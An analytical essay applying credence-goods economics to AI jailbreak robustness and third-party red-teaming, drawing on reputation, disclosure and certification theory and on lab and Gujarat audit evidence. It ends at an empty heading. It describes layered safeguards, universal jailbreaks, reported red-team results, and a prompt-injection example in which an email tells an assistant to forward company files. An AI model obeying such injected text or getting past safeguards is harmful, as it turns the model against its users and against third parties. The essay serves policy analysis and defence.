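# Jailbreak robustness as a credence good, and whether third-party red-teaming makes it visible

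## What jailbreak robustness is and why customers cannot check it

Jailbreak robustness is how well an AI model's safeguards hold up against people who try to get past them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to models that can help with software, biology and much else, and they try to stop those models from helping anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Customers can hardly tell how hard the safeguards are to get past, either before they buy or after years of use. Economists call a good with this property a credence good.

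In some markets an outside body tests a hidden quality and tells buyers what it found. Government institutes, hired specialists, public competitions and leaderboards now do something similar for AI models through third-party red-teaming, in which people outside the company try to break a system's safeguards. What buyers cannot see is the first factor in whether the results let buyers, investors and regulators tell strong safeguards from weak ones, and in whether developers gain or lose business as a result.

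### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. These safeguards come in layers, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the usual ones. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. It also limited a less restricted version to approved organisations and searched past traffic for patterns of misuse. No single layer is reliable, but an attacker has to deal with all of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth". Other developers are adopting it too, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

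The hard part of building a classifier is deciding which requests to block. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to break in. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as developing working attack code, low-risk dual uses such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign uses such as debugging. It intends the classifiers to block everything in the first two groups, and deliberately blocks a large fraction of the third as a safety margin. A prompt that fools the classifier only slightly will land in this margin, where a full answer does little damage. But a safety margin also means more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than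 in any earlier launch.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful one gets only a specific dangerous behaviour out of the model. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of prohibited help, so that a user can work with the model "as if its safeguards were not present" (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the UK government's AI Security Institute attacks models professionally, similarly distinguishes getting a model to say one toxic thing from having a recipe that gets accurate, harmful information out of it every time. A person planning a serious attack has many questions, so a trick that works once is not much use to them.

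### A worst-case property

A system's jailbreak robustness is how much effort, skill and money the easiest successful attack takes, and attacks that fail have no bearing on it. Robustness is therefore a minimum, while most of the qualities people care about in a product are averages. For example, a translation model that gets 98 sentences in 100 right is a good one.

Suppose a tester sends a model ten thousand ordinary harmful requests, drawn at random from a large pool, and the model refuses every one. The tester can then be 95% confident that the model's failure rate on that pool is below about 0.03%. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker, because he doesn't choose his requests at random. He tries something, looks at how the model responds, changes the wording and tries again, and he needs to succeed only once. If he finds a universal jailbreak, he can use it for everything else he wants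 to ask, and so can anyone he gives it to.

The two kinds of evidence can differ widely, as they did at the launch of Fable 5. One outside partner sent the model harmful single requests about planning cyberattacks, developing attack code and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Yet Anthropic reported in the same announcement that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. These findings are consistent with each other. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them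 at scale.

Whether a model can be broken at all does not distinguish one product from another. The AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but the effort required varied. An expert needed about 10 minutes and an already public attack to break one model, but had to spend more than seven hours and invent a new attack to break another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Expert hours may not be a fair measure (Davies calls the metric "pretty rough"), but a forty-fold difference is hard to attribute to noise alone.

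A model's capability is easier for customers to see than its robustness, but it is a poor guide to it. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to break, but the effect was small. Davies attributes the large improvements to companies spending money and effort on particular defences, which customers cannot observe. That spending was also uneven. His team took around five hours to jailbreak one model on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, and recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A developer's safety document can therefore be accurate in showing a model as very strong, even if genuine examples of the model saying something vile appear on social media within days.

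### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as a shirt, before paying for it, but learns the quality of an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only by consuming it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, such as repair work, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

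Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) that economists have since used the term for two different problems. In the original one, an expert seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A mechanic, for example, both diagnoses a broken-down car and sells the repair. He can replace an engine that needed only an adjustment, do too little, or charge for a part he never fitted. The driver can see afterwards whether the car runs, but not whether he needed everything he paid for. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk.

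The other problem is simpler and involves no diagnosis. A shopper who wants tuna from boats that do not harm dolphins knows what she wants, but she cannot tell whether a tin contains it, even after eating it. Buyers of organic food and electricity from low-emission plants have the same problem.

Jailbreak robustness is mainly like the tuna example, because customers know without an expert's help that they want a model that resists attackers, but they cannot see how well the model they get does so. It also slightly resembles the mechanic example. The developer decides how wide to make the safety margin, and a customer whose request is blocked cannot easily judge whether the block was necessary or, like a needless new engine, excessive.

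Some customers could learn something about a model's robustness. In the tuna version of the problem, quality is "expensive to judge even after purchase", so a buyer with enough money might still be able to judge it. A large bank could hire specialists to attack a model for a week. If they broke it, the bank would know for certain that the model could be jailbroken. If they failed, it would know only that these people had failed in a week, on the subjects they tried, against the classifiers running at the time, which developers do change. For most customers, the exercise would cost more than the answer is worth.

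Commentators cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) think that the complexity of AI systems, the secrecy about their training data and the speed of change make it extremely difficult even for businesses to evaluate their risks fully. Customers in general see the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a single product, so a careless firm can benefit from the reputation of careful competitors. Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders have trouble verifying the commitments, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in its *Second key update*. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists how auditors and users can assess safeguards as an open problem in the field, and adds that companies may have little incentive to give researchers the access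 they would need.

### What the customer does see

The evidence about safeguards that customers see every day is misleading, because stricter safeguards can look worse when they interrupt legitimate work. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* mentioned that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

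When the classifiers make the opposite error and miss a stranger's attack, the paying customer's session is unaffected, so the customer has no reason to complain. Even the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped with it, let alone which one. When a developer tightens its safeguards, customers therefore notice the extra harmless requests that get flagged but not the added protection. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to close a bypass that outside researchers had reported. Anthropic said the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer with no interest in jailbreaks would see only a worse tool.

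A customer also cannot treat annoying refusals as a sign of robustness. A wide safety margin does block some attacks, but a badly built classifier can frequently refuse honest users and still be easy for a skilled attacker to bypass.

### Harm to the customer and harm to other people

So far "attack" has covered two things that need to be kept apart, because customers have quite different reasons to care about them.

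One is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page make a model act against its own user. For example, an assistant that reads a company's email might open a message with instructions to forward the company's files to a stranger. Because the customer is the victim, the customer would want to know which model resists such attacks best and would have good reason to pay more for it, but may well be unable to tell.

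The other is misuse, in which the user is the attacker and wants help with, say, a weapon or a cyberattack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, has a separate category for misuse. The network company Cisco, in its summary of the taxonomy, describes the aim as outputs that could harm others. Those others are mostly neither the buyer nor the seller of the model, and economists call such harm an externality.

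Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why the missing information and the externality both lead companies to spend too little on safety. Customers who cannot assess how risky an AI system is cannot adjust what they will pay for it. And when the harm falls on people who are not customers, the company may not bear the cost even if everybody is perfectly informed. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. In the same way, prompt injection can harm an AI company's customers, and misuse can harm people who are not customers.

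Suppose a safeguard reduces the expected harm to the customer by *a* and to everyone else by *b*, and let *k* be the burden it places on the customer, counting both a higher price and the nuisance of false positives. Society is better off with the safeguard whenever *a* + *b* is greater than *k*, but a fully informed, self-interested customer will choose it only when *a* is greater than *k*. For prompt injection, *a* is large, so good information may be enough to change what customers buy. For misuse, *a* is close to zero, so even a perfectly accurate test result could leave the customer's choice unchanged. It might even lead him to choose weaker safeguards if they interrupt him less.

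This view of customers is pessimistic, since some also care about harm to others. Some shoppers buy dolphin-friendly tuna because they care about harm that will never affect them, and a public institution might feel the same about the model it uses. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about sellers, whose staff and investors often care about more than profit. They treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case for analysis, not as a description of real companies. Harm to third parties can also affect customers through government action. In June 2026, a US order prompted by a jailbreak report led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5.

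Still, preventing misuse burdens customers more directly than it benefits them. To catch new jailbreaks, Anthropic began retaining all business traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, which it conceded "carries real costs for us with customers". Microsoft had faced the same difficulty years earlier with facial recognition, which buyers can use against people who never agreed to it. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft asked for regulation that would make every company invest in reducing such risks.

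## Economic theory: when sellers invest in quality that buyers cannot see

Stronger safeguards cost a developer money whether or not its customers can see them. Since 1970, economists have studied when sellers will invest in quality that buyers cannot observe. A seller might do so to protect its reputation, stand out from worse rivals, avoid liability or earn a certifier's label. All of these motives weaken if nobody ever learns anything about the quality.

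### How hidden quality drives out good products

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) models a market for used cars in which each owner knows the quality of their car but buyers know only the average. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold.

Suppose the going price is 1. Only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75 to buyers, so they won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price, the cars on offer are worth just three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no trade takes place.

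The market for AI models has not collapsed, and the theory doesn't imply that it should. Customers can see much of what they are paying for, such as how well a model writes code, so only the quality they can't see is at risk. A developer also chooses how much to spend on safeguards, whereas the quality of a used car is already fixed. But Akerlof's more general point still applies. When buyers judge a product by the market average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that made its model much harder to jailbreak would slightly improve people's opinion of AI models in general, and its competitors would share the benefit.

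Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and a licence shows that a doctor or barber has reached some standard.

### Reputation depends on failures coming to light

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether a brand name could guarantee quality without help from the courts. They assumed, in reputation's favor, that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never again trust it with a product they can't inspect. Even so, a firm that sells at the competitive price will cheat, because that price only just covers its costs and it loses nothing when its customers leave. To prevent this, customers have to pay a premium high enough that the future premiums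 a firm would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working-paper version of an article he published in 1983, calculated how large the premium must be. Let *c* be the cost of making the good product, *c*₀ the cost of the worst product the law allows, *p* the price of the good product and *r* the interest rate between one purchase and the next. A firm that keeps its quality up earns *p* − *c* every period, and that stream is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/*r* today. A firm that secretly switches to the worst product earns *p* − *c*₀ once and then leaves the market. Honesty pays if

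*p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

Competition from new firms pushes the price down to this level. If the good product costs $10 more to make and the interest rate is 5%, the premium is only 50 cents, so reputation is a cheap way to secure quality.

This calculation assumes that buyers always discover the quality after one period. Shapiro then considered attributes that are "difficult to detect even after purchase", and gave safety features as his example. If the quality goes unobserved with probability *γ*, his condition implies a premium of

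(*c* − *c*₀) × *r*/(1 − *γ*).

With the same $10 cost difference, the necessary premium is $1 if buyers learn the truth half the time and $25 if they learn it 2% of the time. The premium grows without limit as the chance of learning the truth approaches zero.

Klein and Leffler mention in a footnote that quality in their model is an experience characteristic, which buyers discover through use. Their model also requires customers to know which firm made a bad product, because otherwise the whole industry suffers for it. When someone misuses a jailbroken AI model, buyers may not discover the flaw through their own use, and may not know which firm made the model.

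Reputation can still reward quality when buyers observe it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, modeled markets where consumers cannot fully judge quality even after consumption. High-quality firms still had more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others. Reputation could work this way for prompt injection, where the victim is a customer and sometimes finds out. It is less promising for misuse, because the customer whose jailbreak worked is not dissatisfied and the other customers notice nothing.

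Another weakness of reputation is that it rewards good quality only after a delay. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that because of this delay, sellers who set their quality only once choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed. The delay matters more for an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

Shapiro's formula also gives regulators a reason to set a minimum standard. A higher standard raises *c*₀, which leaves a firm less to gain by cutting quality and so lowers the premium that honest firms need. But a higher standard also takes the cheapest products away from people who would have been happy with them.

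### Voluntary disclosure

Buyers would not have to wait for failures if good sellers volunteered evidence of their quality. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained why sellers should do so, using the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost. If the seller claims on the label that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to print the exact number, so disclosure does not need to be compulsory as long as lying is illegal.

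Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows many facts about his product and can conceal but not misstate them. Buyers treat whatever he withholds as bad news, so he withholds nothing. If AI developers were in his position, the one with the strongest safeguards would publish its test results, and the next strongest would follow to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, until only the weakest had a reason to stay silent.

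Developers are not in that position, partly because they cannot prove the claim that matters. A developer can show that certain attacks failed, but not that no easy jailbreak exists. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can verify. For such cases he suggested a warranty. It is hard to check how well a car was built but easy to see that it has broken down, so a confident manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns.

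A warranty against jailbreaks would be harder to write than one against product breakdowns. In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas the chance of a jailbreak also depends on the number and skill of the people attempting one. Customers might also arrange a jailbreak themselves to collect the payout.

Buyers also need to understand the evidence. Grossman's doctor might have done important research on ulcers, but to explain it he would have to give the patient about four years of medical school. Milgrom modelled a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has run 50 tests and its customers will read only three results, it will show them the best three. Sensible customers will infer that the other 47 results were no better than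 the worst of those three, but they won't learn how much worse they were.

Finally, buyers have to notice when a seller is hiding something. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyers can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." But a developer may not know how robust its safeguards are, because nobody has yet found the easiest attack.

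That ignorance lets developers that do know hide bad results by staying silent. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, but half of the sellers have never counted theirs, and buyers can't tell which half. The unlabelled boxes now include all the uncounted ones, which hold 50 apples on average, as well as those whose sellers counted too few to want a label. In equilibrium, buyers value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. Sellers who have counted more than that still disclose, but those who have counted fewer leave the label off and pass as uninformed.

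### Liability and certifiers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a market for expert services can work well even without reputation if either of two rules holds. Under liability, the expert can't supply the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. Under verifiability, the expert can't charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one. The result assumes that all customers have the same needs and valuations and stay with the expert who diagnosed them. With verifiability alone, for example, experts set prices that earn them the same margin on both treatments, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one.

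An AI developer doesn't diagnose its customers, so the proof does not apply directly. The two rules are still useful for asking whether anyone can hold a developer liable for weak safeguards and whether anyone can check what it supplied. Liability is easier to enforce for car repairs, because a car that needed a new engine and got only oil still won't run. Buyers of tuna sold as dolphin-friendly, or of a model with weak safeguards, get no such signal.

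A certifier can test the hidden quality and report on it to buyers, but certifiers have their own interests. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that a monopoly certifier may do best to reveal only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose a certifier labels every box of apples that isn't empty. Buyers assume that unlabeled boxes are empty and that labeled ones hold 50 apples on average, so even a seller whose box holds one apple will pay up to the price of 50 apples for the label. If the label gave the exact number, a seller with ten apples would pay at most the price of ten, because the label could not add more than that to the value buyers see in the box.

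In practice, certifiers often do not publish detailed results. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* reports that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products and gives participating firms pass/fail labels, typically keeps the exact results confidential. The paper also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the exact energy use and expected cost.

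Lizzeri's result applies better to companies that sell testing than to a government institute, which doesn't depend on fees. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal all their information. Even a self-interested certifier can be better than none. In Albano and Lizzeri (2001), *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, such a certifier gives the seller more reason to supply good quality, although quality stays below the level full information would produce.

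If a pass/fail label for jailbreak robustness required a system to withstand all expert attacks, every system that the AI Security Institute has tested would fail. A useful label would need a threshold between the weakest and strongest safeguards on the market, such as a minimum number of hours that experts need to break the system.

Even an honest and detailed certifier affects what developers work on. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a strong reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. The familiar example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and neglects whatever the test leaves out.

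For an AI developer, the measured task might be a low attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of attack attempts that get past the safeguards. If customers reward a low rate, the developer has reason to train its model against attacks like those in the set. Some of that training may help against other attacks, but some will take effort away from attacks that nobody is measuring. Davies's team found much stronger protection on biological requests than on other harmful subjects, which is the pattern this theory would predict. That isn't strong evidence for the theory, though, because biological misuse may deserve more protection.

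### Two models of AI markets

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, modelled two competing AI companies that each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality model. The better model makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires an initial investment. The company that makes it can buy truthful certification, and the more it buys, the more users understand how good the model is. Let *v* be the value of the extra reliability to a user, *λ* the fraction of users who understand the certificate and *ℓ* the nuisance of slower answers. On average, users perceive the advantage of the better model as

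*λv* − *ℓ*,

while its real advantage to them, before price, is *v* − *ℓ*.

Suppose the reliability is worth $10 a month, the delay costs users $2, and one user in ten understands the certificate. The better model is worth $8 a month more than its rival, but users on average value it at $1 less.

The model contains what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. For a certain range of investment costs, both companies sell the low-quality model even though total welfare would be higher if one of them invested. This happens even though the certificate is accurate, because too few users can reward the company that earns it. If both companies invest, neither gains customers from the other, and each earns what it would have earned if neither had invested, minus the cost of the investment.

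They also compare three remedies. Certification works only through the users who understand it. A minimum standard works regardless of what users understand, but it bans fast, cheap models that are good enough for low-stakes work. Liability also works regardless of what users understand, because it makes unreliable models more expensive to sell. They suggest combining the remedies by reducing the liability of companies that pass an audit.

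The paper is mainly about hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that chatbots produce, which limits what we can infer from it about jailbreaks. Everyone who uses a more reliable model benefits from it, including those who never read the certificate. But safeguards against misuse mostly benefit people other than the user, so *v* is close to zero, and *λv* − *ℓ* is negative even if every user understands the certificate. Zhang and colleagues mention that the buyer, the user and the person harmed are often different people, but they leave harm to outsiders out of the formal model.

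Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, studied the separate problem that the quality of an audit may itself be hard to judge. They simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools. In the main simulations, these tools cost the auditor one unit of profit and let it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while an auditor without them never catches one. The companies can see which kind of auditor they face, but the government can't.

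A flat government payment to every auditor changes nothing, because poor auditing is still more profitable. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, though it seems more efficient. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, collects no bounty and stops investing in its tools. The companies then become unsafe again.

In Bova et al.'s model, paying every auditor encourages good auditing if the money is taken back from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If poor auditors catch nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing. They set the payment at 1.2 units and the extra cost at 1, and many auditors, though not all, then invest in good auditing.

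This solution is less reliable for the AI industry for two reasons. First, only a few companies make the most capable models, and paying auditors helped less when the simulated market had about 10 AI companies instead of 50. Second, the government has to find out what an auditor missed. Outsiders sometimes publish jailbreaks after a model's release, which would help. But if an auditor lost its payment whenever someone later found any jailbreak, probably no auditor would keep its payment. The rule would have to state how easy a jailbreak must be to find before the auditor is penalized for missing it.

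### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how testing could change a developer's decision. Suppose strong safeguards cost $20m a year more than weak ones, counting the engineering and the business lost to false positives. If the public learned of a serious failure, the developer would lose $400m of business. Without outside testing, the yearly chance of the public learning of one is 2% with weak safeguards and 0.5% with strong ones, so the expected yearly losses are $8m and $2m. Strong safeguards would reduce expected losses by $6m a year but cost an extra $20m, so the developer does not invest in them.

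Now suppose outside testers publicly expose 50% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. The expected losses rise to $200m and $40m, and strong safeguards save $160m. This assumes that all of the business at risk actually leaves after a failure. If only a share *s* of it does, investment pays when

*s* × $400m × (50% − 10%) > $20m,

so the developer breaks even when 12.5% of that business responds.

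| Situation | Chance of exposure, weak safeguards | Chance of exposure, strong safeguards | Saving if all the business responds | Share that must respond to cover the $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside testing | 2% | 0.5% | $6m | Impossible, even at 100% |
| Testing separates strong from weak | 50% | 10% | $160m | 12.5% |
| Testers break nearly everyone | 95% | 90% | $20m | 100% |

In the last row, the testers are more successful than before, but the developer has less reason to invest. Strong safeguards save $20m, which only just covers their cost if every customer at risk responds. The developer's incentive depends on the difference between the two chances of exposure, and more testing alone can reduce that difference.

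More informative reporting could widen the gap again. Suppose the testers also published how long each break took, and customers counted only a break within an hour as a failure. If the testers broke 50% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones within an hour, the saving would return to $160m.

The example also suggests why a developer with strong safeguards might not welcome testing. Its expected loss rises from $2m to $40m when testing begins. It benefits from testing only if it also gains business, for example from weaker competitors whose failures the testers expose. In Klein and Leffler's model, too, good sellers need a reward in addition to the penalty for bad ones.

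### Four conditions for a reputational asset

A reputational asset is a known quality that wins a seller business, or whose loss drives business away. Together, the models imply that jailbreak robustness becomes such an asset only if a test separates strong safeguards from weak ones, the result reaches people who understand it, those people act on it, and a developer with weak safeguards can't cheaply fake a good result. In the calculation above, separation is the gap between the two chances of exposure, and *s* depends on how many people understand the result and act on it. Faking closes that gap by making a weak system look like a strong one.

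A developer could fake a good result without lying, by choosing an undemanding auditor, publishing the best three results out of fifty, or training its model on the attacks in a known test. A result is hard to fake when the developer controls neither the choice of attacks nor the decision to publish, and when the attackers can adapt to the defences they meet.

Even people who understand the result perfectly may not act on it when the risk is misuse, because much of the harm is an externality that falls on others. Suppose a safeguard costs each of a million customers $20 a year, and each year prevents $1 of expected harm to each of them and a total of $100m to other people. Society gains a net $81m a year from the safeguard, but a self-interested customer who knows all these figures will still choose the model without it.

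The response would then have to come from someone with a different reason to care, such as a customer who cares about harm to others, a business that fears the government will cut off its model, or an investor who expects lawsuits. A government can also fine the developer directly. In the calculation above, where testing exposes 50% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a fine of $50m for each exposed failure would give the developer the same incentive as losing 12.5% of the business at risk. Without the testing, the chances of exposure are 2% and 0.5%, and the fine would have to be about $1.3bn to have the same effect.

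## Evidence from other markets: experiments and published quality scores

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, a market for expert services works well if either liability or verifiability holds. Dulleck and colleagues tested both rules on 936 students and found that liability worked but verifiability had almost no effect. Economists have also studied real markets in which a regulator or a private company began testing a quality that buyers could not see. Some of these schemes improved quality, but at least one left the people it was meant to help worse off.

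### A credence-goods market in the laboratory

The students played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller could tell which. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Anyone who did not trade got 1.6 points.

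The experiment had 16 versions, one for every combination of four features. With liability, the software blocked treatments that were too weak, and with verifiability, it blocked charges for treatments the seller had not supplied. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, they could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose one.

| Version of the market | Buyers who traded | Buyers needing the expensive treatment who got the cheap one | Share of possible gains achieved |
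|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability only | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

Verifiability failed because sellers rarely set the prices the theory predicted, which would have given them the same margin on both treatments. Only about 4% of their price offers did this. Nearly all the rest made the cheap treatment more profitable, and sellers then supplied it to many buyers who needed the expensive one. Having the mechanic put the old part in the trunk therefore protects a buyer less than the advice suggests. The equivalent for an AI developer would be proof that it runs the classifiers it describes, which would not show whether they stop a skilled attacker.

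Reputation brought sellers more customers but did not make them more honest. Buyers in that version of the experiment earned 0.75 points a round, less than half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may have been too trusting because they could recognise sellers.

Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found large benefits from reputation in a nearly identical game. The main difference was that their buyers always needed high quality, so they detected every act of cheating. In the credence version, a seller who always supplied the cheap treatment went undetected half the time, because half the time the buyer needed nothing more. Shapiro's formula implies that reputation should still be fairly cheap to sustain at that rate of detection, so reputation worked less well in the laboratory than the theory predicts. The experiment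 may understate how well reputation would work for AI, because the students could not tell each other about bad sellers and knew which round was the last. But customers of an AI developer with weak safeguards against misuse learn of a failure far less than half the time.

The success of liability in the experiment is harder to apply to jailbreak robustness, because the software ruled out inadequate treatments and no buyer had to sue anyone or prove that a treatment had failed. That is closer to a perfectly enforced minimum standard than to the threat of a lawsuit, and a regulator could not enforce such a standard for jailbreak robustness without first having a good test. Even in the laboratory, buyers paid more under liability, about 7.8 points for a treatment compared with 7.1 without any protection. Sellers also still overcharged, usually charging for the expensive treatment when the buyer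 had needed and received the cheap one.

In the version of the experiment with no rule to protect buyers, 27% of sellers supplied the right treatment in every round, although cheating would have paid better. Some AI developers may likewise invest in safeguards that nobody rewards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. Under a system the state's High Court set up in 1996, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from working for the same factory more than three years in a row.

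Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in two regions and changed the rules for them. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same outlets. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

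Towards the end of the second year, engineers also took readings at some of the factories still under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings, and the new rules cut that share by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

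The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings count for less. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

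Because the trial introduced the reforms together, it cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the rechecks or the pay. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at once, so there was no randomised comparison.

A developer that hires its own red-teamers is in a similar position to a Gujarat factory if it can replace them when it dislikes their findings. How much power it has over them depends on the contract. A central fund and random assignment would be easy to copy in principle, but only a few groups can attack a leading AI model well, so there would be few to choose from.

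The rechecks are harder to copy in AI red-teaming. The engineers used the same methods as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks, so a pattern of large gaps between their readings pointed to false reporting. Two red teams can get different results even when both report honestly. If one fails for a week and another succeeds in an hour, the second may have had a better idea. A recheck of AI testers could still cover the repeatable parts of their work, such as whether they ran the attacks they listed and whether the jailbreaks they reported work.

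Gujarat's factories knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI developer could similarly tighten its classifiers during a test. Unannounced tests of the product customers use would make this harder.

### Ratings shopping and security certificates

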